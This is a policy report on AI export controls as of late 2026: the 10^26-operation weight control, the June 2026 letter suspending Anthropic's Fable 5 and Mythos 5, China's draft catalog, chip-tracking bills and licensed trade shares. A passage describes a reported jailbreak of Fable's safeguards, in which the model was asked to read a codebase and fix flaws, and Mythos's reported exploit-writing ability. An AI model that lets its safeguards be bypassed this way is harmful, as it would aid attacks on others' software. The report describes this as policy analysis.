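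Rented computing leaves fewer traces than a shipment. An inspector can count the servers in a data center and find them all where the exporter said they would be, even if the customer using them is in Beijing. The useful evidence is in the operator's contracts, payments and network records. A Chinese developer can also rent through a reseller in a third country, or through several resellers that each take fewer than 760 H100s. The rule covers indirect access, so the arrangement would still be illegal if the total exceeded the limit, but the operator would have to discover that the resellers were acting together.

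BIS has the most influence over operators that want to keep growing, because they need regular supplies of new chips and one refused license could cost them more than a Chinese customer pays. An operator that already has all the chips it needs, and whose main customers are Chinese, has less to lose if BIS restricts its future purchases.

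## Controls on AI models themselves

BIS restricts chips and rented computing to keep certain companies from training strong AI models. That would achieve little if the same companies could get a finished American model. A model's weights are a file, and a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each take one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its developer's help or permission.

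In January 2025, BIS added such files to its control list under ECCN 4E091, but it never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two finished models by letter for 18 days, relying on a much broader legal theory.

### What 4E091 covered

The entry covered a model's weights if the developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it and had not published them. That number is 100 trillion trillion. Engineers often estimate training operations with a simple formula:

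- Operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models when BIS wrote the rule, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold.

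A developer would need about 32,000 H100s for three months to reach 10^26 operations, assuming the chips ran at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed. The same training would take more than ten years on 759 H100s, the most that fit within the Remote Access Rule's limit.

The license requirement for weights applied worldwide, as did the one for top-tier chips. But an exception let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export the weights anywhere except arms-embargoed countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. For example, an American company could have installed its own model in its own data center in India without a license if it met BIS's security conditions for storing the weights.

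BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to models trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology, even if the weights had never been in the United States. The *AI Diffusion Rule* gave cloud companies another "red flag", a warning sign that obliges an exporter to investigate. It applied when they helped a customer from certain countries train a model large enough to fall under 4E091, because the customer might then take the weights home.

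### The exclusion of open models

BIS left out open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. The EAR don't cover published information, and BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Restricting these would achieve little, because anyone could download a more powerful open model.

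Because of this second exclusion, 4E091 would have freed some models from control over time, whereas the chip thresholds don't do this for chips. Whenever a developer anywhere published a stronger open model, weaker closed models would no longer have been controlled. Gates had asked for controls to loosen in this way in 2010. A Chinese developer could also have freed American models from control by publishing a better one.

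Developers could avoid the control by publishing their weights. An American company would have needed a license to send its best weights to one customer in Shanghai, but could have posted them without a license on a public website where anyone there could download them. The control therefore relied on developers wanting to keep their weights secret, which the leading American ones mostly did for commercial reasons.

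### How the threshold would have worked in 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than the 10^26 threshold. He added that public estimates of how much computing the company used for training had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed on social media that the count includes later training as well as the first stage.

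So 4E091 would not have covered most of the year's models from one of the leading American developers, though it might have covered the largest. In a forum comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models, exceeding 10^26 operations. He uses 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for the first Fable model, and guesses that newer training methods get about three times as much from each operation. If both guesses are right, a developer using those methods could now match that model with 10^26 operations, which is right at the limit.

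The chip thresholds cover more products as chips improve, but as training methods improve, stronger models can stay under a fixed limit on training operations. Larger training budgets push the biggest models above that limit, but BIS would still have had to keep lowering it to cover a given level of ability.

Other measures have their own problems. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to pace AI development by "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. That measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. A limit on loss could therefore treat models alike even when their capabilities differ. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude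 Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

Anthropic would rather test what finished models can do, among other things. An export rule could also use such tests, but they are harder to apply than an operation count. A developer can estimate that count before training begins, but the results of a capability test depend on who runs it and how hard they try.

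### The June 2026 letter

4E091 covered copies of the weights. It would not have stopped a foreign customer from using a model that stayed on an American server, and that kind of use was the Commerce Department's concern in June 2026.

Earlier that year, Anthropic had given selected users access to Mythos. It then released Fable, which has the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards, to the general public. On 12 June, the company received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or providing it to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

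In response to the letter, Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, saying it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice. Its other models stayed available.

The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass the safeguards that stop them from helping with an attack. Mythos could reportedly find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

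Anthropic disputed that this justified a shutdown. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as narrow, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

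Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government didn't publish its evidence. But if Anthropic was right about the other models, a letter to one company did little to keep the ability from foreigners. The government could reply that a small gap in the safeguards may lead to a larger one. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which bypasses the safeguards very broadly, though nobody had yet found one for Fable.

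Export controls were also an odd tool for this problem, because a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, while an export license requirement applies only to foreigners. The letter resembled a product recall more than it did the earlier controls, which aimed to keep China from building its own advanced AI.

### From partial exemption to withdrawal

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mayer Brown notes that the letter contained no exemptions for Fable.

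The same day, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. The government had requested this under a voluntary process that an executive order set up on 2 June. The result was similar to the exemption for Mythos, but without an export control.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic began to restore Fable gradually, and MLex's summary describes Mythos as cleared for release to US organizations. The company also announced what it would do from then on:

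- give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release
- assign dedicated research teams to the government's security priorities
- work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them

These promises appeared in a company announcement, not as terms in a published license, so outsiders can't tell which ones the government insisted on. Bove also points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale. A company in that position may agree to many conditions that export law doesn't require.

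### Two legal grounds and a new kind of export

By Mayer Brown's account, the Commerce Department relied on two powers:

1. The 2018 export control act lets it set interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.
2. The EAR let BIS require a license for specified exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

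The second power fits the fear of attacks by foreign spies, and Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' offensive abilities gave it a factual basis. But the power concerns particular countries, and the letter covered every foreign person in the world, a use the firm calls "without precedent".

The letter also treated the model itself as the controlled item, which was new, since 4E091 had covered model weights. Under the EAR, "technology" is information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The department would ordinarily have to identify that other item, but Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not do so.

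The larger step was to treat access as an export. Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to summarize a contract. The model's weights stay on a server in Virginia, and she receives only the summary. Under the cloud advisory opinions that BIS had followed since 2009, this was not an export, but the June letter required a license for it. Members of Congress who support the Remote Access Security Act evidently think BIS needs a new law to regulate such access.

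A narrower argument was available, based on Fable's outputs. If Fable writes a working cyberattack for a customer abroad, the attack code leaves the country, and the EAR already restrict some software for breaking into computers. Mayer Brown suggests that the department may have been concerned with these offensive outputs rather than AI models in general. That concern could justify controlling such outputs, but it is a weak reason to require a license for unrelated ones, such as a contract summary.

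In November, BIS tied its limits on rented computing to the shipment or transfer of the chips, which let it avoid calling access an export. That approach would not have worked for Fable, because Anthropic was already running the model in the United States and had nothing to ship.

### The customer's lawsuit

A customer soon challenged the letter in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. The company, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked the court to cancel the directive and forbid its enforcement. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the law. Challengers need a basic objection like this because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies.

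The government gave the customer most of what it wanted when it lifted the controls before the end of June. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order the government has withdrawn, unless they think the government is likely to do the same thing again. A short-lived directive is therefore hard to test in court, even when it disrupts the work of millions of people.

### What outside lawyers made of it

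The letter's scope surprised lawyers more than its form. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), published in the legal journal Just Security, noted that the department had often used private letters to restrict chip sales, and that public rules had often followed. But it called this letter's scope unprecedented and contrasted it with the Trump administration's "hands off" approach to exports of AI models.

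Just Security also reported speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That history doesn't prove a political motive, and the Amazon report could also explain the timing. Because the letter is private, the public can't compare the evidence against Anthropic with the evidence against its competitors, which makes the motive hard to judge.

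Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Mayer Brown warned that the same reasoning could extend to any cloud product that finds software flaws. It suggested that BIS could instead publish a control in 0Y521, a category for items that BIS wants to restrict before writing a permanent entry. Developers would then at least know which technical features worried the government.

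The June directive covered less technology than any other AI control of the period, only two products from one company, but it restricted the most people. It applied to more than 95 percent of the world's population, including the citizens of every American ally, and the shutdown that followed affected Americans too.

### Model controls in force in December 2026

The May 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covered 4E091, the control on model weights, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The November 2026 rule removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no reason for the removal in its announcement of that rule.

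That leaves no public control specifically for AI models, although some general restrictions still apply. Unpublished weights probably still count as technology under the EAR, even without their own classification code. If so, an American developer would need a license to send them to Huawei or another company on the Entity List, to an embargoed country, or for a prohibited military or intelligence use.

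An exporter needs a license to sell a single H100 to an unlisted startup in Beijing, but apparently not to send it the weights of a frontier American model, unless the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Developers have strong commercial reasons not to send the weights, so the gap may matter little in practice, but it is still strange in a policy meant to limit China's access to advanced AI.

In May 2025, BIS also issued a policy statement on using advanced chips to train AI models. BIS warned that exporters and cloud companies may need a license to help train a model if they know it will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another D:5 country. The policy does not cover the transfer of a finished model.

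The government can also send another letter like the one in June. Such letters are private, so others may already exist.

### China's draft controls

China's commerce and science ministries, by contrast, proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 40 technologies to the catalog of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Twenty-three concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban the export of 14 and require permission for the other 26.

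The prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. They also include AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that serve national defense, core government work or key information infrastructure. Beijing would thus ban some exports because of the data used to train a model or the institution that uses an agent, neither of which BIS considered in 4E091.

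DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft's controls on commercial models target those two groups. Under a test based on rank, a model could leave the control when better ones overtook it. The test would also cover a highly ranked model however little computing its developer had used, which would avoid the problem that Kaplan's figures show in the American threshold. But officials would have to choose a ranking, and developers might then have a reason to score slightly worse on it.

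The ministries also distinguished between handing over technology and providing a service. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API), the usual way for other companies' software to send questions to a model. Under these provisions, a Chinese developer would need permission to install a restricted model on a Jakarta bank's own servers, but not to let the bank send questions to the same model in Hangzhou.

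| | ECCN 4E091 | June 2026 letter | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above 10^26 operations, unless weaker than the best open ones | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Top-ranked models, advanced agents and models trained on sensitive national data |
| Sending a copy abroad | License, with an exception for companies from partner countries | License | Permission or a ban, depending on the technology |
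| Online use from abroad | Not covered | License | API access not covered |
| What became of it | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 | Lifted after 18 days | Proposed in October 2026 |

The Chinese draft's approach to online access is closer to BIS's old cloud opinions than the June letter's was. The draft lets Chinese companies keep selling AI services to foreign customers while the technology stays in China.

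The proposal may be partly a response to Washington. The commerce ministry, however, presents the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The catalog is not yet final, but under a related measure, China has required companies to register some technology transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

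Open models pose the same difficulty for Beijing as they did for BIS. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have won users abroad by publishing their weights. If China treated publication as an export, its strongest models could lose those users, but if it didn't, a developer could avoid the control by publishing a model's weights.

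## Further controls that were planned or proposed

China's new catalog was still a draft in early December 2026, and the United States also had unfinished controls. Some came from the executive branch, which can issue and drop rules quickly. Others were bills in Congress, which take longer to pass but are harder for a president to trade away in talks with Beijing. Three of the bills were close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill.

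Officials and lawmakers also dropped several plans, including one of the broadest, so a list of only the surviving plans would make the controls seem to be growing faster than they are.

### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to check who each foreign customer was and who owned it, much as banks do, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. If a foreign customer might be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the company would have had 15 days to tell the Commerce Department.

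The proposal relied on emergency powers rather than the EAR, and renting out chips would still not have required a license. Its main purpose was to collect information, although the department could also have restricted accounts held by particular people or from particular countries.

BIS had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty on his first day back, and the proposal appears to have stalled. The Remote Access Rule revived part of the idea, but only for data centers overseas, so their operators now have more reason to ask who owns a customer than operators of data centers in the US do.

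### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations to federal agencies. One was to explore using location features in AI chips to check that the chips had not ended up in countries of concern. Such checks would only enforce existing limits.

Another proposal was to control the subsystems of chipmaking machines, which would extend the controls to more technology. The United States and its allies controlled the main machines but did not control many of the parts inside them. A Chinese toolmaker could therefore buy foreign components and build its own machine around them. The plan also recommended using the foreign direct product rule and tariffs against allies whose companies sold China what American companies could not.

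BIS withdrew its Action Plan rule from White House review in March 2026 and does not appear to have turned the proposals on location checks or subsystems into rules by early December. Location checks and pressure on allies then made more progress in Congress.

### The software controls that never came

On 10 October 2025, the day after China widened its rare-earth controls, Trump announced that the United States would control exports of "any and all critical software" from 1 November. He didn't define the term, which could have covered the programs engineers use to design chips and aircraft, and perhaps much ordinary business software.

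The administration did not go ahead with these controls after Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, less than three weeks after it had threatened them. They would probably have covered more technology than any chip rule since 2022.

The backlog of approved additions to the Entity List is on hold rather than dropped, since BIS could publish the names at any time.

### The defense bill and the GAIN AI Act

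Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers try to attach other bills to it. Opponents of those bills would then have to vote against the whole package to stop them.

In 2025 the Senate attached the GAIN AI Act to a larger bill. The act would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

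A month later, BIS adopted a weaker form of the idea behind the GAIN AI Act, requiring exporters of H200s to certify that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders. The act's main purpose was to protect American buyers in a shortage, and it would not have added a technology or a country to the controls.

In July 2026, the House narrowly passed its version of the next year's defense bill, by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of Trump's war in Iran, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason. That month, Republican Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The plan was to include the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act too, and China objected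 at once, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

The three bills gained support in the fall because of the Megaspeed case. US officials accuse a former Megaspeed executive of having links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia has rehired as chief executive, acknowledged a relationship with her but told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three bills, shortly before his committee questioned Huang. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the bills needed.

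On 8 December Mike Rogers, a senior House Republican, released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026). It runs to more than 4,000 pages and also contains provisions on forests and water projects. The House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). As of 9 December neither chamber had voted on this text, which would also need the president's signature.

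Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers should leave the chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

### A ban on Blackwell chips

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell family to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already reviews applications to sell the B200 to China with a presumption of denial, so the ban wouldn't stop any sale that BIS normally allows.

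The act would stop the president from changing that policy. In August 2025, Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a slower version of Blackwell, which the act would prohibit if the slower chip still counted as Blackwell-class. The ban would also have a minimum duration, whereas the performance thresholds in 3A090 have no expiry date. If Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the ban would last until at least the end of June 2028.

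Congress would get 30 days to block a license for other advanced chips, presumably including the H200. Lawmakers did not publish the 2026 approvals until months after BIS had granted most of them. The waiting period would let them object before the chips left the country.

Congress could object to a sale, however, without being able to stop it. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has been unable to overturn an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a measure that the president signs, or override his veto with two thirds of each chamber. A president is unlikely to sign a measure against a license that his own government has approved. Congress already has a similar power over arms sales, and when it voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. The window might therefore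 let Congress delay and publicize sales more often than block them.

Before the final text came out, American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reported that the act would also require the government to verify that recipients don't support threatening military or surveillance activities. It would also make exports to trusted allies easier, under strict security conditions.

### Finding a chip after it is sold

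The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, told the Senate hearing that every chip leaving the country "should be tagged", as Faisal reported.

One method is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and a trusted server in neighboring Singapore checks on it:

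1. The server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this chip answered and not another computer.
4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the answer.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and longer through real cables. A reply faster than that proves that the chip isn't in Shenzhen, but a slow one proves little, because the network may be busy. If a chip doesn't reply at all, someone may have smuggled it, or the owner may have switched it off.

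The method also depends on keeping the key secret. If a smuggler can copy it, a cheap computer in Johor can respond to the check in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The check shows a chip's location but does not identify who is renting it.

The bill doesn't require this method. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and gives it up to a year to impose the requirement (Rehman, 2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a forum post, Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a data center's operator could move incriminating equipment before an inspection they expect. "Periodic" does allow predictable visits, but the department could also order surprise ones.

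The bill also requires the companies to report suspected misuse, according to American Action Forum. The chip industry opposed the tracking requirements, but Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, the bill's sponsor, that they were technically feasible, according to Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to adopt its tracking software. The US government could use the software's data in audits.

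The act would enforce existing limits without adding new ones, but it would affect many buyers. The March version covers advanced chips exported to any foreign country, so a bank in Frankfurt that needs no license would still receive chips subject to a tracking requirement.

### Remote access in two bills

The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control access to restricted technology over a network, even if the technology never crosses a border. The House has passed it, but it was not among the three bills that lawmakers named as part of the December defense package.

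The package does address remote access, in language that Republican Senator Dave McCormick supported. Chris McGuire, who served on Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defense bill would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. BIS had already done much of this for large rentals with the Remote Access Rule in November. A law would give the requirement a firmer legal basis and make it harder for BIS to withdraw.

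The two bills may not cover the same data centers. Faisal says the defense bill's language is aimed at Chinese companies that use chips in overseas data centers. The Remote Access Security Act would also cover some foreign use of computing in the United States, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. If both descriptions are right, only the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia.

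The act could also reach beyond chips, since American Action Forum describes it as covering cloud access to restricted technologies in general. If the government put a model on the control list, the act might let it require licenses for online use of that model, as the government tried to do by letter with Fable and Mythos in June 2026. The act would grant only the power to do this, and BIS would still have to write a rule. IST expects that carrying out the act would require cloud companies to check customers' identities more closely, which was the aim of the proposal BIS left unfinished in 2024.

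### Chipmaking machines and the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines from companies such as the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give partner governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If Trump signed it on 31 December 2026, they would have until 30 May 2027.

After that, Washington would have strong leverage, because the machines depend on American technology. For example, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for its lithography machines. McGuire says the bill would require a ban on using US technology in exports of several critical tools that companies can still sell to China. The United States could therefore restrict a machine even if the Dutch government refused to.

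IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported in October that the bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing machines in China and put as much as $9 billion in sales at risk. Lawmakers have since softened the bill to let companies service the restricted tools with American permission. Because China already has many older machines, the servicing rules could matter more than the limits on new sales.

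ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. In late November, a Dutch minister said the MATCH Act went too far and would put European industry at a disadvantage (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). ASML opposed the act in December, warning of knock-on effects throughout the chip industry (Boero, 2026, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act*).

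The act would extend the controls to more technology by restricting tools that are still on sale. It would also extend American authority over foreign-made products and, according to American Action Forum, target subsidiaries and front companies that buy for restricted firms. It would expand the controls more than either of the other two measures in the defense bill.

On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the act might have to wait until the next year, but the text that Rogers released that evening included it.

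### What each plan would change

| Measure | What it would change | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification of cloud customers (2024) | Mostly enforcement; possible limits on some customers | Apparently stalled |
| Action Plan: location checks | Enforcement | No rule found; similar requirement in the defense bill |
| Action Plan: chipmaking subsystems | Adds technology | No rule found |
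| "Critical software" controls (2025) | Adds technology | Dropped |
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American buyers priority | Removed from the 2025 defense bill; partly reflected in the H200 rule |
| AI OVERWATCH Act: Blackwell ban | Puts an existing restriction into law | In the defense bill |
| Defense bill: remote access | Restricts a use, mostly one that BIS already controls | In the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Enforcement, but for buyers worldwide | In the defense bill |
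| MATCH Act | Adds technology and widens authority over foreign goods | In the defense bill, softened |
| Remote Access Security Act | Allows controls on a new use, including inside the United States | Passed by the House only |

Only three of these measures would clearly extend the controls to more technology. One is no longer under consideration, one has produced no known rule, and the third, the MATCH Act, is still pending. Most of the other pending proposals would make existing limits harder to evade or harder for the president to relax.

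### Early 2027

Several deadlines fall close together:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress begins, and bills that the old one hasn't passed expire |
| 10 January 2027 | The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments on the Remote Access Rule close |
| 17 February 2027 | Overseas data centers need licenses for existing large services to Chinese companies |

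The Affiliates Rule returns automatically on 10 January unless BIS acts before then. China's pause on its rare-earth controls ends the same day, so both governments have a reason to extend their pauses again. The Remote Access Rule is already in force, so nothing changes automatically when its comment deadline passes.

Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress and, judging by their recent positions, are unlikely to loosen the controls. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Warren joined in pressing Trump over AI export controls as he met Xi in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and is in line to lead it. Some prominent Republicans want tighter controls too. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition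 with China, backed another bipartisan bill on AI chip controls in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026).

The new Congress's work depends largely on whether the defense bill becomes law. If it does, the Commerce Department will have to write rules on tracking and remote access, and lawmakers can question officials about how strictly they apply them. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act would have to start again in both chambers unless the Senate passes it in the last weeks of the old Congress. If the defense bill fails, supporters of the other three measures would also have to start again.

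The bill would also prevent Trump from offering Beijing a suspension of the ban, unless Congress gave him a way to waive it. He was able to suspend the Affiliates Rule because it was a BIS regulation, which BIS could change itself.

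## How much trade and technology the controls cover

Less than 1 percent of US exports to China in 2022 went under a BIS license, so the controls are very narrow when measured by trade. But they cover almost all new data-center AI chips. Some common measures of the controls' reach even fall when BIS tightens a control.

### The licensed share of exports

Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, quote the BIS figures for 2022. American companies exported $153.8 billion of goods to China, $1.1 billion of it under a BIS license:

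1.1 ÷ 153.8 = 0.0072, or about 0.7 percent

Soybeans alone made up 11.6 percent, according to USAFacts' *What are the top US exports to China?*, or about 16 times as much.

The licensed share was about 0.5 percent in 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2021) and about 0.4 percent in 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2022). It nearly doubled over the next two years, but the first AI chip rules account for little of that increase because they were in force for less than three months of 2022.

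That is also the latest year for which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists a China report in its *Annual Country Licensing and Trade Analysis*. Anyone who wants a later figure can start from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Data by Export Control Classification Number*, which breaks down exports by classification number, country and license type through 2024.

Not all goods on the control list need an export license. In 2020, 18.1 percent of US exports to China, worth $22.6 billion, were on the list, but only $478 million worth needed a license. BIS had waived the license requirement for the rest or never applied it to China. Estimates of how much trade is controlled can therefore differ by a factor of almost 50, depending on whether they include all listed goods or only those that needed a license.

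### Why a ban counts as zero

The licensed share includes only controlled goods that BIS approves for export. Suppose American companies want to sell China $100 million of goods, $10 million of which need a license. If BIS approves every application, the licensed share is 10 percent. If it refuses them all, exports fall to $90 million and the licensed share falls to zero, even though the controls cover the same goods.

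Thea Kendler, who ran the licensing side of BIS under Biden, told Congress that companies also give up on sales when they expect BIS to refuse a license. The table combines her 2023 and 2024 testimony, both titled *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler 2023, 2024).

| License applications for China | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number reviewed | 5,064 | 4,494 |
| Share of all BIS applications | 13% | 11% |
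| Denied or returned without action | 26% | 30% |
| Average processing time | 90 days | 92 days |

License applications had also fallen by 26 percent between 2021 and 2022. They kept falling after BIS added its chip and equipment requirements, which should have led to more applications if exporters had thought they might be approved. But reluctance to apply isn't the only explanation. Around half of the total decline came from applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List, which fell from 1,751 in 2021 to roughly 700 in 2023.

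American export statistics also miss goods that never pass through the United States. The notes to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with Taiwan, 2022*, part of the same series as the China report, list other omissions: technology sent electronically, American goods resold from a third country, and "deemed exports", in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States.

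The licensed share of exports barely reflects the AI chip sales that the controls stop, because the chips come from Taiwan and, once restricted, mostly didn't go to China at all. In May 2025, Nvidia told investors that the private letter restricting its H20 chip would cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter. US goods exports to China totaled $140.7 billion in 2024, or about $35 billion a quarter, according to the US-China Business Council's *2025 Export Report* (2025). The letter to this one company therefore stopped sales equal to about 23% of an average quarter's exports.

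### License values and approval rates

The dollar values on license applications, by contrast, overstate how much trade takes place under license. *BIS Best Data Practices Part 1*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that China accounted for about 12 percent of applications in fiscal year 2022 but 61 percent of their value, or $204.8 billion of $335.9 billion. The China applications were worth more than all US exports to China in 2022 and nearly 200 times US exports there under license.

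The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) helps explain the difference. A license usually lasts four years, and the applicant estimates how much it might sell in that time. Many licenses go partly unused. Since 2020 the totals have also included foreign-made goods for Huawei, and even goods that Huawei will never receive. For example, an American company must apply for a license to sell test equipment to a foreign factory if it knows the factory will use the equipment on parts for Huawei.

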